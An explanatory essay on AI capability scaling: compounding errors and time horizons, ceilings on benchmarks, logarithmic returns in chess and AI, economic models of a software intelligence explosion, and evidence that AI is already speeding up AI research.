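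The error rate rose as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, and the models made more mistakes afterwards. Earlier errors seem to make further errors more likely because the models are trained to predict likely text. Reasoning before answering fixed this, but making the model larger did not. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't complete four steps in one turn, whereas R1, its reasoning version, completed over 100 and GPT-5 over 2,100.

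Toby Ord's 2025 essay on the "half-life" of AI agents applied the constant-risk formula to METR's data, measuring task length in minutes of human working time instead of steps. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute, its success rate halves each time the task lengthens by one 50% horizon. Its 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon about 1/69. For GPT-5, the formula predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but METR's reported figure is 25 minutes.

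Ord later corrected the model, accepting that the risk of failure tends to fall as a task goes on. This could happen even if each task carries a constant risk, because an agent that hasn't failed in the first hour is probably working on a task where its risk is low. The correction matters most to users who need high reliability. If the risk falls as a power of the time elapsed, GPT-5's 50% and 80% horizons imply a 99% horizon of about 14 seconds, instead of the two minutes that constant risk would give. This is a long extrapolation from a fitted curve, and METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because they would require many more very short tasks and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. METR finds similar trends at 50% and 80% reliability, and expects the same at higher levels.

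### Measures with a ceiling and measures without

Fogelson and colleagues ask whether cheap models will catch up with expensive ones. They compare a frontier developer, whose spending grows exponentially, with a developer on a small fixed budget. Better hardware and algorithms increase effective compute for both, but it grows faster at the frontier. They prove that the performance gap eventually shrinks to nothing on any measure with a ceiling, such as a test with a maximum score of 100%. The gap persists on a measure without a ceiling, unless the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

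The invented error rates below show how the two kinds of measure come apart.

| | Error per step, cheap model | Error per step, frontier model | Gap in accuracy | Gap in 50% horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier | 1% | 0.1% | 0.9 points | 624 steps |
| Later | 0.1% | 0.001% | 0.099 points | about 68,600 steps |

The frontier's lead could vanish on one measure while growing a hundredfold on another. Fogelson's team illustrate this with two software engineers. One checks an agent's code every few hours and wants fewer mistakes in each stretch, so will eventually see little difference between frontier models and those behind them. The other wants an agent to complete the longest tasks it can with tolerable errors, and keeps benefiting from more compute. Similarly, a model might misbehave on a smaller share of tests than its predecessor but still do more expected damage, if its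 greater ability makes each incident worse.

Ceilings can also make progress over time look like a stall. Understanding AI reports that GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% through knowledge alone. The gap to a ceiling of 93.5% shrank by more than half, from 7.1 points to 3.3.

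### Is the logarithm the natural scale?

A capability index avoids the ceilings of individual benchmarks by combining many of them. Its statistical model gives each AI model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, and treats the score as an S-shaped function of the difference. On a given benchmark, a fixed lead in ability therefore multiplies the odds of success by a fixed factor, much as in chess ratings. Fogelson and colleagues cite a 2025 index of this kind by Ho and others that correlates strongly with the logarithm of training compute. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its own index has risen linearly by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason.

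Similar curves appear within a single run. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) followed agents through 71 long research and engineering tasks. It compared a straight-line relationship between score and the logarithm of running time with a curve in which each doubling of time multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. The curve did better in eight of ten task categories. An average can still mislead. The mean score rose from 38.3 to 44.9 while the share of models still improving on a given task fell from 83% to 48%.

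If these are the natural units, Altman's formula is about right, but each step in ability could still be large. One 2026 estimate on the forum LessWrong equates a tenfold increase in compute with about 50 IQ points, roughly the gap between an average person and someone in the top one in 2,300.

Gregory Lewis, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that no scale of capability has equal units. Each degree on a thermometer corresponds to the same amount of something physical, but the size of a point on a capability index depends on the S-shaped curve chosen to relate scores to benchmark results. If an index rises by one for every tenfold increase in compute, then replacing each score with ten to the power of that score gives a new index that rises in direct proportion to compute. Both indices rank models in the same order, and both can fit the same benchmark results as long as the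 curve is changed to match.

This problem is especially severe for IQ, because psychologists set its points by how rare a test result is among people. Another 50 points would take someone from 150 to 200, a score expected in fewer than one person in ten billion, so there is nobody to check the scale against. I think Lewis's objection succeeds, but it counts against both sides, because a straight line on a log plot can't establish whether gains in ability are small or large.

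Time horizons measure AI ability in units that mean something outside the test, the time tasks take humans, but difficulty for AI doesn't rise evenly with that time. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, and rose steadily with the logarithm of time elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. An hour of human work still has a price, so the horizon may be a fair guide to economic value even where it is a poor guide to how much a model has improved.

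### Ability that loss doesn't register

Pretraining loss does not measure the gains from RL, and Kaplan's December 2026 reply to Pachocki shows how large those gains can be. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), on the Japanese site oaoage, lists the figures.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

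GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but ranks third in ability. GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, yet they differ by 15.5 points, about a year's progress at the rate Epoch measured on its similar index. The differences are smaller among Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had almost equal losses and scored 130, 133 and 140. These gains still took compute, for RL and for longer answers.

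Ivanov estimates that at a fixed pretraining loss, scores on Epoch's index rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the rate at the open-weight frontier. To get this estimate, Ivanov predicted the scores of 19 reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, from their pretraining loss and release date. The result barely changed when Ivanov measured loss on web pages instead of code, which weakens Ord's worry that a growing emphasis on code distorts such comparisons. Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate applies to the leading companies' models. The estimate also leaves out the initial jump from adding reasoning, such as the one between GPT-4o and o1, because all 19 models could already reason.

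## Would logarithmic returns rule out an intelligence explosion?

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in the 1960s that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, used computer chess to cast doubt on this in a blog post last updated in January 2018. The Elo ratings of chess programs had risen in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power and the efficiency of chess algorithms both grew exponentially. Elo measures playing strength on a scale where a given difference in points always means the same expected score, so a player who is 100 points ahead should score 64% against any opponent.

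If designing AI is like playing chess, a designer has to become exponentially more intelligent to keep improving its designs at a steady rate. The post models this by having intelligence grow at a rate proportional to its own logarithm. Intelligence at time T is then roughly T log T, which slightly more than doubles each time T doubles, so it keeps growing without exploding. The post calls such returns "very plausible" for machine design, though its only data come from chess.

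### Chess and Go

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, measured logarithmic returns to computing power in chess, Go and weather forecasting. Among chess programs from 1957 to 2019, ten times the computing power was associated with 242 more Elo points. Among Go programs since 1990, the gain was 246 points. Differences in computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in chess ratings and 49% in Go. In weather forecasting, ten times the computing power cut the error of three-day temperature forecasts by a third of a degree Fahrenheit.

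The 88% figure probably overstates hardware's contribution. Chess algorithms improved over the same decades in which computers became faster, and a correlation can't easily separate the two effects. The LessWrong user hippke, who tests chess programs, separated them by running Rebel 6, a program from the 1990s, on a modern machine. About 200 times as much computing added 274 points, or roughly 120 per tenfold increase, which is half of Thompson's figure. Rebel was still 941 points behind the modern program Stockfish 13. Hardware therefore accounted for 23% of the improvement over about 25 years, and algorithms accounted for the rest.

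hippke also reports a test of another program, Houdini 3, in which each version played an opponent that could examine only half as many positions per move. The right-hand column below converts the Elo gains into odds.

| Positions examined per move | Elo points gained | Odds of winning multiplied by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 303 | 5.7 |
| 16,000 to 32,000 | 208 | 3.3 |
| 128,000 to 256,000 | 136 | 2.2 |
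| 2 million to 4 million | 79 | 1.6 |

The gain per doubling falls by about three quarters over ten doublings, so the returns are worse than logarithmic.

### Elo is already a logarithm

A lead of d Elo points means odds of 10^(d/400) to 1. Chess programmers often assume that doubling the computing power adds about 70 points, which multiplies the odds by about 1.5. Ten doublings multiply them by 56. So if Elo rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, the odds rise as a power of compute, and the Princeton post's "merely linear" improvement looks exponential when measured in odds, which is also a reasonable scale.

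Fogelson and colleagues make this point about Thompson's results and about similar ones for the board games Hex, Pentago and Connect Four. They credit Toby Ord with the idea of picturing each game as a lottery in which players hold tickets in proportion to their strength. A program that gains 70 Elo points then holds 50% more tickets than before.

This reply works less well near the top of the scale. Strong chess programs mostly draw with each other, and a draw counts as half a win. If 90% of games are draws and the better program wins all the others, it scores 55%, a lead of only 35 Elo points. No program can do better than perfect play, either. Fogelson's team cites experiments by Andy Jones in which Elo eventually levels off as programs get more compute for each move.

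The falling gains in the Houdini test are a further problem, because a power law requires each doubling of compute to multiply the odds by the same factor. hippke fitted the results with a double logarithm. If Elo rises with the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, even the odds grow more slowly than any power law, so converting Elo to odds doesn't restore the case for an explosion.

But chess may be running out of room for improvement, and AI research may have much more. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, argues that humans are probably far from the limit of intelligence, since they are just the first species on Earth clever enough to do science. An explosion also depends on research output, which neither Elo nor the odds of winning a game measures.

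### The feedback loop

Economists have a standard model of research that deals with this directly, and Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies it to AI. Let S be software efficiency, the amount of useful work that AI does on a fixed stock of computers, and let R be research effort. Then

proportional growth rate of S = k × R^p × S^(−b),

where k is a constant. The exponent p describes how much extra research speeds up progress, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent b describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find as software improves.

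Once AI does all the research, doubling efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same computers, so R grows in proportion to S and the growth rate is proportional to S^(p − b). Each improvement then makes the next one come sooner if p/b is greater than 1, while progress slows down if p/b is less than 1.

If b = 1, each doubling of S takes about 13% less time than the last when p = 1.2, and about 15% more when p = 0.8.

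| | p = 1.2 | p = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months |
| Tenth doubling | 1.7 months | 21 months |
| All ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 2.9 years | 10.1 years |

With p = 1.2, even infinitely many doublings would take less than four years in total. Physical limits would end the acceleration before then.

If research effort grows only with the logarithm of S, progress fades for any positive b, because S^b eventually outgrows every power of log S. Setting p and b to 1 gives the formula in the Princeton post. The post therefore differs from Good largely on whether better software increases research effort proportionally or only logarithmically.

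If intelligence is measured on a logarithmic scale, the possibility of an intelligence explosion depends partly on how much each point raises research productivity. If intelligence rises by one point for every tenfold increase in S, and each point makes AI ten times as productive at research, the logarithm cancels out and R is again proportional to S. If each point only triples productivity, R grows as S^0.48, and acceleration requires p/b to be above about 2.1. Altman's claim that value grows faster than exponentially with intelligence would, if it held for research, be more than enough to offset the logarithm.

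A company can also use better software to run more copies of an AI instead of a more intelligent one. Doubling the number of copies doubles the research effort, even if the returns to intelligence are poor. But some discoveries may need one excellent researcher and be impossible for any number of mediocre ones.

### Estimates of the ratio

The best data come from Stockfish, whose developers measure how many Elo points each update adds. Epoch AI converted these gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, and compared the results with the number of tests run on proposed changes. It estimated the ratio p/b at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could easily be above 1.

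The conversion shows why poor returns to compute needn't mean poor returns to research. If doubling the computing time adds only 30 Elo points, a software update that adds 30 points counts as a doubling of efficiency. When returns to search diminish, it therefore takes more compute to match each software improvement.

Epoch's median estimates for four other fields were all above 1: 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for RL and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. But each estimate relies on a single average rate of progress and uses the number of published authors as a proxy for research effort. The range for computer vision is 0.8 to 2.4. The computer vision data also measure the compute needed to train a model, whereas the feedback loop depends on the compute needed to run one.

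Forethought raises these estimates to between 1 and 4 because they leave out entirely new abilities and improvements made after pretraining. It then lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2 to account for a fixed stock of computers. Both adjustments are educated guesses, and the final range allows for either an explosion or a fade-out.

Software progress could be dramatic even if it eventually fades out. In one of Forethought's examples, the ratio is 0.7 and the first doubling of software efficiency takes a month. Each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, but efficiency still rises about 30-fold in a little under a year.

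### Research also needs compute

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. All these estimates come from periods when computing power was growing quickly, so they may overstate the researchers' contribution, because some of the progress depended on running more experiments. In the Stockfish estimate, the measured input is the number of tests. An AI that proposed ten times as many changes would need ten times the computing power to test them in the same way.

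To add this to the model, suppose research effort R is the square root of the product of labour and experiments, so that both matter equally. If AI labour grows in proportion to S while the number of experiments stays fixed, R grows only as the square root of S, and acceleration requires p/b above 2. But if better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, so that the number of experiments grows in proportion to S too, the threshold goes back to 1.

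*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) gives evidence that the most valuable experiments are large. Josephson's team tested several well-known improvements on a small version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters. Three of these help at any scale, and together they cut the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of about 3.5. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, gives a factor of 10 to 50 at large scale but little benefit at small scale. Josephson estimates that advances like this, which help more at large scale, account for perhaps 99% of the total historical gain. But the team ran no large experiments itself, and did not study RL or other training after pretraining.

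Forethought replies that researchers can often extrapolate from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Josephson answers that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of top chips. If so, companies can avoid full-sized training runs but still need a lot of compute to find the best ideas.

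Training time is a less serious obstacle. A new model can take months to train, which limits how often AI can improve itself. But a company whose training became 30 times as efficient could cut each run to a third of its length and still use ten times as much effective compute. Forethought concludes that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

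The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimate that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They are confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speedup, and tentatively attribute about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't check the 80% estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

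The size of the acceleration is uncertain too. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR says the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier figures are too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

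METR's main measure is Anthropic's version of Epoch's capability index. If such an index rises with the logarithm of effective compute, doubling its yearly rise means squaring the factor by which effective compute grows each year. Ord earlier estimated that effective compute grew twelvefold a year, so it would have to grow 144-fold.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, infers that AI is speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Better software is only one source of progress, so it has to improve two to three times as fast for the overall pace to double. If labour and experiments matter equally, this takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises Cotra's estimate to about ten times as much labour. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

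That agreement is only weak support, since the staff figure is self-reported and Cotra's depends heavily on the assumed balance between labour and experiments. If Cotra is right, the feedback loop is damped, because ten times the labour only doubles the pace. Cotra nevertheless warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over that period.

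Work other than coding may be a bottleneck. If researchers spent half their time on work that AI can't speed up, even instant coding could at most double their useful output. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, has tried to infer the speed-up from how much code Anthropic produces, though others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

Coming up with new ideas may be work of this kind. If people still have to choose the ideas, research effort can't yet grow in proportion to software efficiency, because proportional growth requires AI to do the whole job.

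#### One speed-up or a continuing acceleration?

Progress had also accelerated earlier, before AI could do much research. Using 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, Epoch AI found that the best score on its capability index rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, a 1.85-fold increase in the rate (90% interval 1.3 to 3.1). The acceleration roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning, which are a more natural explanation than AI improving itself.

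The blogger nostalgebraist suggests that each AI company had a single speed-up from RL. If these came at different times, each company's jump would look smaller in data that pool all the companies. That could help explain why METR's estimate falls from about 2 to 1.4. The faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026 fits this explanation less well, because RL is a separate stage of training, but it could still be a one-off gain of another kind.

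A single speed-up makes the line on a capability index steeper but still straight, while a self-reinforcing loop keeps bending it upwards. Epoch AI's comparison included a hyperbolic curve, the shape the feedback model gives when p/b is above 1, but separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models did better on most measures of ability. That favours a single speed-up as the explanation for the change in 2024. For Anthropic, METR has only about a year of data since the pace changed, which is too little to tell a steeper line from a curve.
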